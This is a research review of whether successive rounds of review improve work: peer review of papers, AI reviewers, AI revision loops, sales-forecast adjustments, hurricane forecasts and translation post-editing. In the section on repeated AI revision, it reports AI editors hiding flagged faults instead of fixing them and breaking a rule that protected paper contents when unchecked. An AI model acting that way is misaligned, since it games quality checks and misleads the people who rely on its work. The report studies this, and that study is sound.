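Human reviewers miss most errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, three test papers with nine major errors planted in each. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three papers, or about 30%. They most often caught a bias in how patients had been assigned to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. The three papers were different, so the trial can't show whether a second reading of the same paper would have found more.

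Training reviewers had only a slight effect in that trial. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that the training may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably do little or nothing.

Authors then ignore or only partly follow many comments. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) randomly divided 92 papers at the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* into two groups. One group received the usual reviews. The other also received a review from a senior statistician, who listed information missing from each paper and made 13.5 suggestions on average. Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less fully than those of the usual reviewers, with scores of 2.70 and 3.08 on a five-point scale. The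 researchers suspect that the statistician's requests came too late, since authors who had not thought about a guideline while running a study may be unable to satisfy it afterwards.

Authors who received the extra review also followed the usual reviewers slightly less than the other authors did (3.14 against 3.37), though that difference could easily be chance. If it is real, adding a reviewer draws an author's attention away from the other reviewers' comments and lowers $u$ for those reviewers.

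Whether revision can fix a fault depends on the kind of fault. An author can add a missing confidence interval in an afternoon, but can't rewrite a paper to add a control group that the study never had. Review could therefore make papers much clearer and more complete while leaving the research about as sound as before.

### Manuscripts before and after review

The best-known measurement comes from *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine* (Goodman, Berlin and colleagues, 1994). Experts who did not know the study's purpose scored the submitted and published versions of 111 accepted papers from 1 to 5 on 34 items, which measured the quality of the report rather than of the research. Scores rose on 33 items, but the average rise was only 0.23 points, from a start of 3.5. The largest gains were in the discussion of limitations, generalisations,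 the use of confidence intervals and the tone of the conclusions. Papers in the weaker half gained two to three times as much as those in the stronger half, even after a correction for the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average, as the break-even condition would predict.

Since every paper in that study went through the whole process, it can't separate the reviewers' contribution from the editors' or from the authors' own revisions. An earlier trial at *Medicina Clínica*, reported in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), does this better because it randomly chose which papers would go to a statistician as well as two clinical reviewers. It analysed 115 papers on a 36-item version of Goodman's scale. Papers with only clinical reviewers gained about 4.5 points, or 0.13 per item, while those with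 a statistician gained 9 to 11 points, or about 0.28 per item. Suggesting checklists to the clinical reviewers had no clear overall effect, and scores for clear reporting and for generalising fell relative to the other papers. With 36 items tested, one or two results like that could be due to chance.

The 2011 trial gave a weaker result. With the extra review, 43% of papers improved in overall quality, compared with 20% without it, but the difference in average scores was only 0.25 points on a five-point scale and could have been zero. In both trials, the authors received the statistician's comments together with everyone else's. The trials are therefore evidence for adding a parallel reviewer with different expertise, but they did not test sending a revised paper through another round of review.

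*Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* reports enough data to calculate a keep rate and a fix rate. It compared 446 manuscripts reporting randomised trials with their published versions. Of the 202 manuscripts that mentioned no limitations, 63 mentioned at least one after review. Of the 244 that already mentioned some, 8 no longer mentioned any. If mentioning a limitation counts as correct, the fix rate is 31% and the keep rate is 97%. The share of papers mentioning a limitation rose from 55% to 67%. A second full review with the same rates would raise it to 75%, and further rounds would bring it closer to a ceiling of about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining papers are those whose authors and reviewers had already let the omission pass.

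Review can also take material out. *Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?* counted the different statistical terms in papers submitted to four journals. Among papers that were not rejected in the first round, the count rose in about half, fell in nearly a quarter and stayed the same in the rest. A paper can improve by losing an unnecessary test, so the count shows how much reviewers change a paper but not whether they are right.

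Preprints, which researchers post publicly before journal review, allow a similar comparison across many journals. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* found that the published versions of biomedical papers reported 4.7 percentage points more of the required information than their preprints. Differences were larger in how clearly titles and abstracts presented the main findings. Papers that took longer to reach publication did not improve more. This is only weak evidence that extra rounds add little, because a paper can also take longer when a reviewer is slow or another journal rejected it first.

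None of these comparisons isolates a second or third round. They set an early version beside the final one, however many rounds came between.

### Clearer papers and more correct ones

There is much less evidence that review makes findings more correct. Cochrane's *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies* (2007) included 28 studies. Two suggested that review makes papers more readable and better reported, but the Cochrane team found no convincing study of peer review's core effects. They warned against treating this as proof that review fails, because nobody had done the necessary research.

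Later comparisons suggest that conclusions seldom change. *An evaluation of the preprints*, a study of papers from the start of the 2022 mpox emergency, found that quality was generally low and similar before and after review. Most changes to numerical results did not affect the main conclusions, but three reversed them. *Predicting substantive biomedical citations without full text* reports that Brierley and colleagues found little difference in the number of figures and tables in early COVID-19 preprints after review, so authors had probably run few new experiments. A reversed conclusion can matter more than dozens of improvements in wording, so averages may understate the value of review. But these comparisons give no reason to expect another round of review to correct many findings.

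Some factual errors get through every layer. *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, a Cochrane review, found that copy-editing and the other processes between acceptance and publication seem to make papers more readable and better reported, though only three of its 32 studies were randomised. The review also collected 66 surveys of references in medical journals, in which a median of 38% of citations contained some inaccuracy and a median of 20% of quotations misrepresented the source. Someone has to open the cited paper to catch a false quotation, and an editor who is polishing the prose may never do so.

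### What AI reviewers notice in papers

AI reviewers now catch a large share of planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the weakest, a commercial tool, caught 30. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and their best system caught about 72%. Both top rates are far above the 30% for BMJ reviewers, but the BMJ reviewers read different papers with different errors, and neither AI study had human reviewers read the same papers.

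Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the repeats found no additional errors. Combining different systems raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something instead of altering it. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing.

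Reviewers can catch more citation errors by reading the cited papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers. Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the language models' training already covered the literature.

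A high catch rate can come with many comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the comments not counted as catches were valid, and the original papers surely had faults of their own. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean papers. Still, when Nguyen and colleagues offered their reviewer to the public, users who disliked a comment complained mostly of false positives and minor nitpicks. An author with limited attention may make fewer useful changes in response to fifty comments of mixed importance than to ten good ones.

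### AI reviews at conferences

The largest experiment, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), tested AI feedback on reviews rather than on papers. It randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. An AI system read each selected review and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer, mostly to make vague criticisms more specific. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Those who received feedback used only 17.7% of the suggestions.

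Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these reviews from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the figure does not describe the average recipient. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be chance. The trial did not measure whether the papers improved, and it gave feedback only once, so it offers no evidence on repeated rounds.

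Other conferences have given AI reviews directly to authors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that survey respondents at AAAI 2026, a general AI conference, preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. The organisers' account, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), adds that the system misread some equations and tables and wrote longer reviews than people wanted.

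There is less evidence of actual repairs. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) summarises pilots of a Google tool at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine learning conference. Among participants, 87.3% said the feedback had made their papers clearer, and 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took over an hour to fix. These figures are self-reported, but spending an hour fixing a gap in a proof is probably more than polishing.

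### Papers revised over several rounds of AI review

Studies of automated research systems do test repeated rounds of review, because an AI can revise a paper as often as its operators like. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took 30 papers submitted to ICLR, 25 of them rejected. An AI system revised each paper five times and could rewrite the text, change the code and run new experiments. The original human reviews guided the first revision, and a new AI review guided each later one. The guiding AI reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. A separate AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, raised its score from 5.50 to 6.15.

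Choosing the best revision inflates those gains. If a reviewer's scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of five scores would average nearly 0.6 points too high even if the revisions had changed nothing. Selection can't explain all of the gain, because both reviewers' average scores also rose over successive rounds. The gain was smaller in the outside reviewer's scores, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the reviewer that guided the revisions, although the two may simply use the scale differently.

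The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons and weak evidence, but only 2 of 18 concerning the novelty or significance of the idea. It had been instructed to leave the central contribution alone, which partly explains the low second figure. Some of the execution fixes relied on new experiments, so they went beyond improvements in reporting.

In *HLER* (2026), a system that writes economics papers, the scores levelled off sooner, with most runs settling after two or three rounds. The average score for twelve drafts rose from 4.8 out of 10 to 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 at the end. Clarity rose by 2.1 points, the credibility of the causal analysis by 1.4 and novelty by 0.3. But the same reviewer requested the changes and gave the scores, so it may have been rewarding compliance with its requests.

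Judges can disagree about whether a second version is better. In *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), one AI judge preferred the second-round papers in 77.5% to 87.5% of comparisons across several aspects of quality, while another preferred them in only 47.5% to 62.5%.

Revision can also improve a score while making a paper worse. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured features that distinguish AI-written papers from human ones, such as repeated passages and tables that the text never discusses. AI editors then revised 390 AI-written papers over three rounds. General requests for improvement left many of these faults in place. When the editor received a list of the faults, it often hid them instead of fixing them. In one paper it deleted a repetitive sentence along with four citations, and in another it added mentions of tables throughout the conclusion without saying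 what the tables showed.

The best results came when a second model compared every changed paragraph with the earlier text, the code and the experiment records, and restored the old paragraph if those sources did not support the new one. Removing this check brought the papers closer to human ones on the researchers' measures, but the editor then broke a rule meant to protect the paper's contents in 23% of rounds, compared with none when the check was in place. The researchers' measures concern how a paper's parts connect, so even a perfect score would not show that its results are true.

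### Meaning and variety

Editing for clarity can change what a writer says. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares how people and language models edit human drafts. It represents each essay as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. People revising their own essays moved them short distances in various directions. The models moved them much further, all in the same direction, and changed the argument as well as the style. If the same happens over several rounds of editing, adding a model from a different company would not cancel the shift in meaning.

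Other evidence is more reassuring about content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more uniform but preserved its core content. The two results are compatible if the models keep the subject and main points but alter the stance. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites earlier research that found such changes in essays. In a medical abstract, replacing "may reduce the risk" with "reduces the risk" would keep the topic and make the sentence clearer, but it could make the claim false.

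The loss of variety is harder to notice because it does not appear in any single text. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, also described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. An editor who compared each draft with its revision could approve every change and still end up with a less varied collection.

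## Adjusting forecasts in stages: when to change a number and when to leave it

Forecasts are easier to evaluate than manuscripts. At the end of the month, a company can compare the number of units it sold with every version of the forecast it kept. It can therefore measure what each person in the chain contributed, which was not possible in most studies of journals. Because a sales forecast is almost never exactly right, the measure is the size of the error before and after each change, and the keep rate and the fix rate don't apply directly.

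### Scoring each step

In a typical company, software first produces a statistical forecast from past sales. A demand planner, the employee responsible for the forecast, adjusts it. Departments such as sales, marketing and finance then meet and agree on a figure, which an executive may override.

Forecast value added is the change in accuracy that one of these steps produces. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) explains how companies calculate it. They first compare the software's forecast with a naive one, such as that next month's sales will equal this month's, to check that the software is worth having. Then they compare the forecast's accuracy before and after each person or department changed it. Companies including Intel and Nestlé have used the method.

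Suppose a company sells one product, and a promotion raises its sales in the second month. The average error is the average distance between the forecast and actual sales, and the value added is how much lower that error is than in the row above.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Average error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 100 | 140 | 90 | 110 | | |
| Naive forecast | 110 | 100 | 140 | 90 | 30 | |
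| Statistical forecast | 104 | 108 | 110 | 106 | 15 | +15 |
| Planner | 108 | 135 | 110 | 103 | 10 | +5 |
| Consensus meeting | 112 | 145 | 115 | 108 | 11 | −1 |
| Executive | 120 | 150 | 120 | 118 | 17 | −6 |

The planner knew about the promotion and raised the second month's forecast from 108 to 135, which cut that month's error from 32 units to 5. The planner's small changes in months 1 and 4 made those forecasts slightly worse. The people in the meeting and the executive then raised every number, and the final forecast was less accurate than the software's. A manager who compared only the software's forecast with the final one would find a loss of 2 units and might tell everyone to stop adjusting forecasts. With the score for each step, the manager could keep the planner's adjustments and drop the executive override.

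A step's score also depends on the forecasts it receives. If the meeting had left every forecast 10 units too low, the executive's habit of adding 5 to 10 units would have made the forecasts more accurate and looked like insight.

For a single forecast, the condition for a helpful change is simple. Let $e$ be actual sales minus the forecast before the change, and let $\delta$ be the change. The error shrinks only if

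$$|e-\delta| < |e|,$$

which means that $\delta$ has to go in the right direction and be less than twice the size of $e$. If the forecast is 600 and sales turn out to be 580, every upward change does harm, and a downward change helps only if it is smaller than 40 units. The more accurate the forecast already is, the less room there is for a change that improves it.

Doherty objects that forecast value added cannot distinguish insight from luck. If a marketing manager raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales do go up, the slogan may have had nothing to do with it. Michael Gilliland, whose 2010 book made the method popular, advises companies to measure over many periods before they praise or blame anyone. Doherty replies that no amount of data would confirm the reason behind an adjustment.

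A company deciding whether to keep a step mainly needs to know whether it reliably helps. If random changes help half the time, which is a generous assumption, someone making ten of them has a 38% chance of improving six or more forecasts. Six successes in ten are therefore weak evidence of a planner's skill. The chance of at least 120 successes in 200 random changes is only about 0.3%, if the forecasts are independent.

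### Planners' adjustments in four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) studied four companies that manage supply chains, comparing over 60,000 of their forecasts with actual demand. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

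*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the four companies, reports that their staff adjusted 75% of the statistical forecasts on average. The companies, all based in Britain, were a national retailer, an international food company, a subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company and a manufacturer of cleaning products. The average must weight them unequally, because the food company adjusted 91% of its forecasts and the retailer only about 8%. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they probably had no time to change more.

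The adjustments brought modest gains for the effort involved. Outside the retailer, they reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The pharmaceutical company alone held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time.

Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes work better because planners tend to make them only when they have reliable information about a coming event. A planner who doubles a forecast and is wrong will have to explain it to senior managers. Many of the small changes seemed to be a way for forecasters to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and fewer of the later ones, because they get tired. If so, whether a forecast gets changed depends partly on its product's place on the agenda, which is unrelated to the forecast's accuracy.

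Optimism seems to be the problem with upward changes, and colleagues in sales and marketing encourage it. In the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of upward changes went in the wrong direction. Removing half of those would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points. If the companies had allowed only downward changes, adjustments would have reduced the average error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

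Part of that contrast may come from how the researchers measured error. Percentage errors penalise high forecasts more heavily, because a forecast can be more than 100% too high but not more than 100% too low. When sales are 50, for example, a forecast of 150 is 200% too high. But the choice of measure can't explain why so many upward changes went in the wrong direction.

Upward changes doubled the retailer's average error, from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the forecasters were often estimating the level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out of stock. Such numbers are bound to look too high when judged as estimates of likely sales.

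This case supports another of Doherty's objections, that forecast value added measures accuracy but not the cost of errors. Running out of a product can cost a shop more than storing a few extra boxes. The retailer's approach still had problems, since its forecasters had never worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable, and other managers could easily mistake their figures for likely sales. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then allowing separately for the costs of being wrong.

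### What the adjusters knew

The usual argument for human adjustment is that people know things the software does not, such as the date of the next promotion. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones typically helped, especially when they were large.

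The researchers found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Forecasters seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting sales. This matches what Fildes and Goodwin had seen in review meetings, where people closely studied the latest movements in a sales graph, often ignored older data and readily found explanations for random swings. A planner who does this adds no outside evidence, because the software has already used the same sales figures, and probably a longer run of them.

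Companies could find out which reasons for adjusting forecasts deserve trust if they wrote the reasons down. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to do so, but none of the four companies the researchers observed collected the reasons effectively.

The 2024 reanalysis also found that a procedure for removing bias from the adjusted forecasts made them more accurate. Some algebra shows how a correction can rescue adjustments that do harm as they stand. With $e$ and $\delta$ as before, suppose the company makes only a fraction $c$ of each adjustment. Averaged over many forecasts, the squared error changes by

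$$\mathrm{E}[(e-c\,\delta)^2]-\mathrm{E}[e^2] = (c^2-2c\beta)\,\mathrm{E}[\delta^2], \qquad \beta=\frac{\mathrm{E}[e\,\delta]}{\mathrm{E}[\delta^2]}.$$

Here $\beta$ is roughly the number of units by which a forecast needed to move for each unit that the planner moved it. Making the adjustments in full ($c=1$) helps only if $\beta$ is above one half. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the full adjustments increase the average squared error by $0.2\,\mathrm{E}[\delta^2]$, but making 40% of each one reduces it by $0.16\,\mathrm{E}[\delta^2]$. Adjustments that tend to go the right way but too far are therefore still useful if they are scaled down. Upward changes would probably need to be scaled down more than downward ones, and the company would have to estimate both scaling factors from its own past adjustments.

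Neither the four-company study nor the reanalysis scores each human step separately. Both compare the software's forecast with an adjusted one, which may already have been through both a planner and a meeting. They are good evidence about human adjustment as a whole, but they can't show whether a company's meeting improves on its planner's forecast or whether its executives undo good work.

### Chains in which people may leave the number alone

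*Sequential collaboration* (Mayer and Heck, 2022) reports three studies in which several people in a row worked on the same estimate. They answered general-knowledge questions or located European cities on a map. The first person in each chain gave an estimate, and each later person saw only the latest version and could change it or leave it. The chains had four or six people, who did not know their position or how often others had changed the estimate.

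As the chain went on, people changed the estimates less often and by smaller amounts, and the estimates became more accurate. The final estimates were about as accurate as the average of independent estimates from the same number of people, and sometimes more so. That is a demanding standard because averaging cancels many individual errors. Mayer and Heck later built a computational model of the process, and an experiment with longer chains confirmed its predictions (*Modeling dependent group judgments*, 2024).

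Their explanation is that people decide whether to change an estimate based on how much they know. Someone who knows roughly where Rome is can move a marker that is too far north, while someone who has no idea can leave it alone. If enough people do this, those who know more have more influence on the final estimate, without anyone having to identify them.

*Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration* (Mayer, Broß and Heck, 2023) reports three experiments that tested this explanation. In the first, the researchers measured 281 people's knowledge by having them locate 17 cities unaided. The participants then saw markers for 40 other cities, supposedly placed by earlier participants. The researchers had actually placed each marker either correctly or at one of three distances from the right spot. More knowledgeable people moved the markers more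 often, and their moves improved accuracy more. But they also moved correct markers more often than less knowledgeable people did, which the researchers had not expected.

The second experiment manipulated expertise instead of measuring it. Participants estimated the number of dots in a picture, and half of them learned to divide the picture into nine squares, count the dots in a typical one and multiply by nine. This cut their average error from 36% to 20%. As before, these trained "experts" made more and better changes than the untrained "novices", but they also changed correct numbers more often. Their method gives only an approximate count, so a correct number could look wrong to them.

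In the third experiment, 457 people worked in chains of two, and the second person saw what the first had left. Experts changed correct numbers less often than novices did and badly wrong numbers more often, but the two groups made changes about equally often overall. The simple version of the explanation, that people who know less make fewer changes, therefore held in two of the three experiments. The more consistent result was that experts made better changes.

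The order of the two people also mattered. Chains of two experts ended with the smallest errors and chains of two novices with the largest. Mixed chains did better when the expert went second. Experts changed novices' numbers more often than they changed other experts' numbers. Novices changed both about equally often, and when they changed an expert's number, they tended to make it worse.

Working alone in this experiment, experts were off by 27% on average and novices by 56%. If a novice replaced a random half of an expert's estimates with independent guesses, the average error would rise to about 42%. If the novice replaced only one in ten, it would rise to about 30%. So a weak reviewer at the end of a chain does little harm if they rarely change anything.

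These chains improved on their starting points more reliably than company planners did, for several possible reasons. They began with one person's guess, which is far easier to improve than a good statistical forecast. Someone in the chain might also have known the answer, whereas nobody knows next month's sales. And participants had no manager to impress. Even so, they often changed numbers that were exactly right, perhaps because they assumed the researchers wanted changes.

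It is also unclear how much the chain itself contributes. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier research in which independent estimates also became more accurate when people could skip questions. The benefit may come mostly from the freedom to leave a question alone, which an organisation could also give to reviewers working in parallel.

### Hurricane forecasters and AI models

The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and wind speed every six hours. The forecast is a human judgement based on the output of many computer models, which serve as drafts. According to the National Weather Service, forecasters began using new AI models as guidance during the 2025 season.

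*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's hurricane model for the same storms and times. The table shows the average errors for forecasts made one, three and five days ahead.

| Average error in 2025 | Forecast | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, position (nautical miles) | Official | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
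| | DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, position (nautical miles) | Official | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| | DeepMind | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic, wind speed (knots) | Official | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| | DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, wind speed (knots) | Official | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| | DeepMind | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's three-day position errors were 18% smaller than the forecasters' in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. The forecasters' wind speed predictions were about as accurate as the model's in the Atlantic and more accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. These samples are small. The five-day figures come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storm.

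Forecasters would have done better at most lead times if they had copied DeepMind's predicted positions. But 2025 was the first season they used such models, and they had no long record by which to judge which one to trust. By 2026 they had a full season's results, and the gap had not closed. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), an article by a Florida television station's hurricane specialist, gives results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's position forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, while the two were about equally accurate on wind speed.

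Some of that gap is deliberate. A model's forecast can swing from one run to the next, and it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps moving. The Center's forecasters therefore change their forecast gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had smaller average errors but jumped around far more than the official ones. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the storm's path sooner. Like the retailer's planners, the forecasters are partly aiming at something that average error does not measure. It is unclear how much of the 30% this explains.

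Forecasters have to know which parts of an AI forecast to ignore. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the European weather centre's AI model also beat the official forecasts of hurricane position in 2025, but showed essentially no skill at predicting wind speed. Anyone who trusted its wind speed forecasts because its position forecasts were good would have made serious mistakes.

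Software can make some of these corrections without a human reviewing each forecast, because the errors are predictable. In August 2026 the European centre added an automatic correction for its AI model's tendency to underestimate storms, and in tests on 2025 data this cut the model's wind-speed error to a third. Local 10 reports that the best wind-speed forecasts of the 2026 season so far came from a program that combines several models and corrects each for its known biases. People may still have an advantage with unusual storms. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 were better than the available models at predicting which storms would strengthen rapidly, though most of that period came before DeepMind's model was in use.

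### Overriding machine-learning forecasts of demand

Doherty argues that companies should stop collecting human overrides and spend the money on better algorithms. The main evidence is the M5 forecasting competition, which used sales data from the American retailer Walmart. All 50 top-performing methods used machine learning, and the winner was a student with little forecasting experience.

That result shows that an algorithm can forecast retail sales well without advice from the sales and marketing departments. But the competition compared forecasting methods and did not test whether people could have improved the winning forecasts. Doherty's critique first appeared on the website of Lokad, which sells forecasting software.

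Better algorithms make overriding a forecast riskier, because they leave less error to correct. An override based on a hunch about the sales graph is therefore less likely to help than it was in 2007. But an override based on information the algorithm never received, such as news of a factory fire or a rival's product recall, can still remove a large error.

### Language models that adjust a forecast

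Some AI forecasting systems now make this distinction explicit. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026), a language model first chooses a quantitative method suited to the question, looks up the data it needs and calculates a base probability, $p_0$. It then searches for relevant facts that the calculation left out, and gives each one a multiplier, $m_i$, above 1 if the fact makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely. The multipliers apply to the odds, so the final probability $p$ follows from

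$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n.$$

If the base probability is 40% and a piece of news multiplies the odds by 1.5, the forecast rises to 50%. If the system counts the same news twice because it appears in two articles, the forecast rises to 60%. To prevent this, the language model must check that each fact is not already in the base calculation, and merge or drop facts that share a cause. Successive human reviewers can make the same mistake. A planner may raise a forecast for a promotion, and the sales department may then raise it again without knowing that the number already includes the promotion.

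Cao and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash on questions about events that resolved in April and May 2026. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the base probabilities for every language model and every set of questions. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, GPT-5.4 scored 0.1225 with the full system and 0.1342 when it searched freely and then stated a probability. The market's prices scored 0.1494. The adjustments may have helped so consistently because, unlike most of the planners' changes, they required new evidence.

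Language models can also change a forecast too little. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) asked small open models for a forecast, then showed them a relevant news item and asked again. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, they compared the change with how far people on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved over the same period. The models often moved in the same direction as the people, but by much less. In the algebra above, that corresponds to a $\beta$ greater than 1, where a larger adjustment would have been better.

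The comparison somewhat favors the people on Metaculus, who could read everything published in the meantime, while each model received a single news item. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the systems companies would use for forecasting now.

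## Editing translations twice: human and machine post-editors

A European standard published in 2006 requires translation companies that follow it to have someone other than the translator revise every translation. When a machine produces the draft, a linguist usually post-edits it first, which means correcting the draft instead of translating from scratch. A second linguist may then revise the corrected text.

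A sentence has many acceptable translations, so researchers can't measure a translation's error by subtraction, as a company can with a sales forecast. They often rely on trained raters, who use a scoring method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) to mark each error and classify it by type and severity. A minor error generally adds one point to the score and a major one adds five, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). A paragraph with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and lower scores are better. Longer passages have room for more errors, so the scores are only useful for comparing translations of the same text.

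### Eleven workflows compared at Google

*Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of producing a translation, using 460 paragraphs for English to German and 1,175 sentences for Chinese to English. The drafts came from professional translators, the best system in a 2023 machine translation competition (GPT-4 for German) or a middling system. Either a professional or Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra then corrected the draft, with Gemini working from automatic feedback about likely errors. One set of human translations also got a second human edit from linguists who had not worked on the first.

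These are the average error scores per segment:

| Languages | Draft | No edit | One human edit | Two human edits | One model edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Human | 3.79 | 3.53 | 3.70 | 2.76 |
| | Best machine | 3.30 | 2.98 | | 3.36 |
| | Middling machine | 6.45 | 3.83 | | 4.02 |
| Chinese to English | Human | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| | Best machine | 2.22 | 1.87 | | 1.94 |
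| | Middling machine | 3.98 | 2.23 | | 2.45 |

The eleventh workflow was the competition's own human translation, which nobody edited. It scored 2.80 in German and 5.63 in English.

Liu and colleagues sorted the workflows into groups, so that everything in one group was significantly better than everything in the groups below. In German, the human translations with one and two human edits were both in the second group, significantly better than the unedited translation and significantly worse than the version that Gemini had edited. It is surprising that the twice-edited version was significantly better than the unedited one, because their scores differed by only 0.09 points. The grouping does not show that the second human edit did real harm, even though the score rose from 3.53 to 3.70. In English, all three edited versions of the human translation were in the top group and the unedited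 one was in the second. The first human edit therefore helped significantly, but the grouping does not show whether the second edit's further gain was more than chance.

Two human edits were also expensive. The company's costs are confidential, so Liu and colleagues assumed that a human edit costs 60% as much as a human translation and that running a model costs almost nothing.

| Workflow | Relative cost | Group, German | Group, English |
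|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Human translation, one human edit | 1.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Human translation, two human edits | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Human translation, model edit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best machine draft, human edit | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

On these assumptions, the twice-edited human translation cost more than three times as much as a machine draft with one human edit, and was no better in either language.

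Editing helped weak drafts most, as expected from the ceiling in the simple model. In German, human editing lowered the middling machine's score by 2.62 points but GPT-4's by only 0.32, which narrowed the gap between them from 3.15 points to 0.85. The draft still mattered, and so did the choice of translator. The two unedited human translations differed by 0.99 points in German and 3.58 in English, differences much larger than the improvement from any human edit of a human translation.

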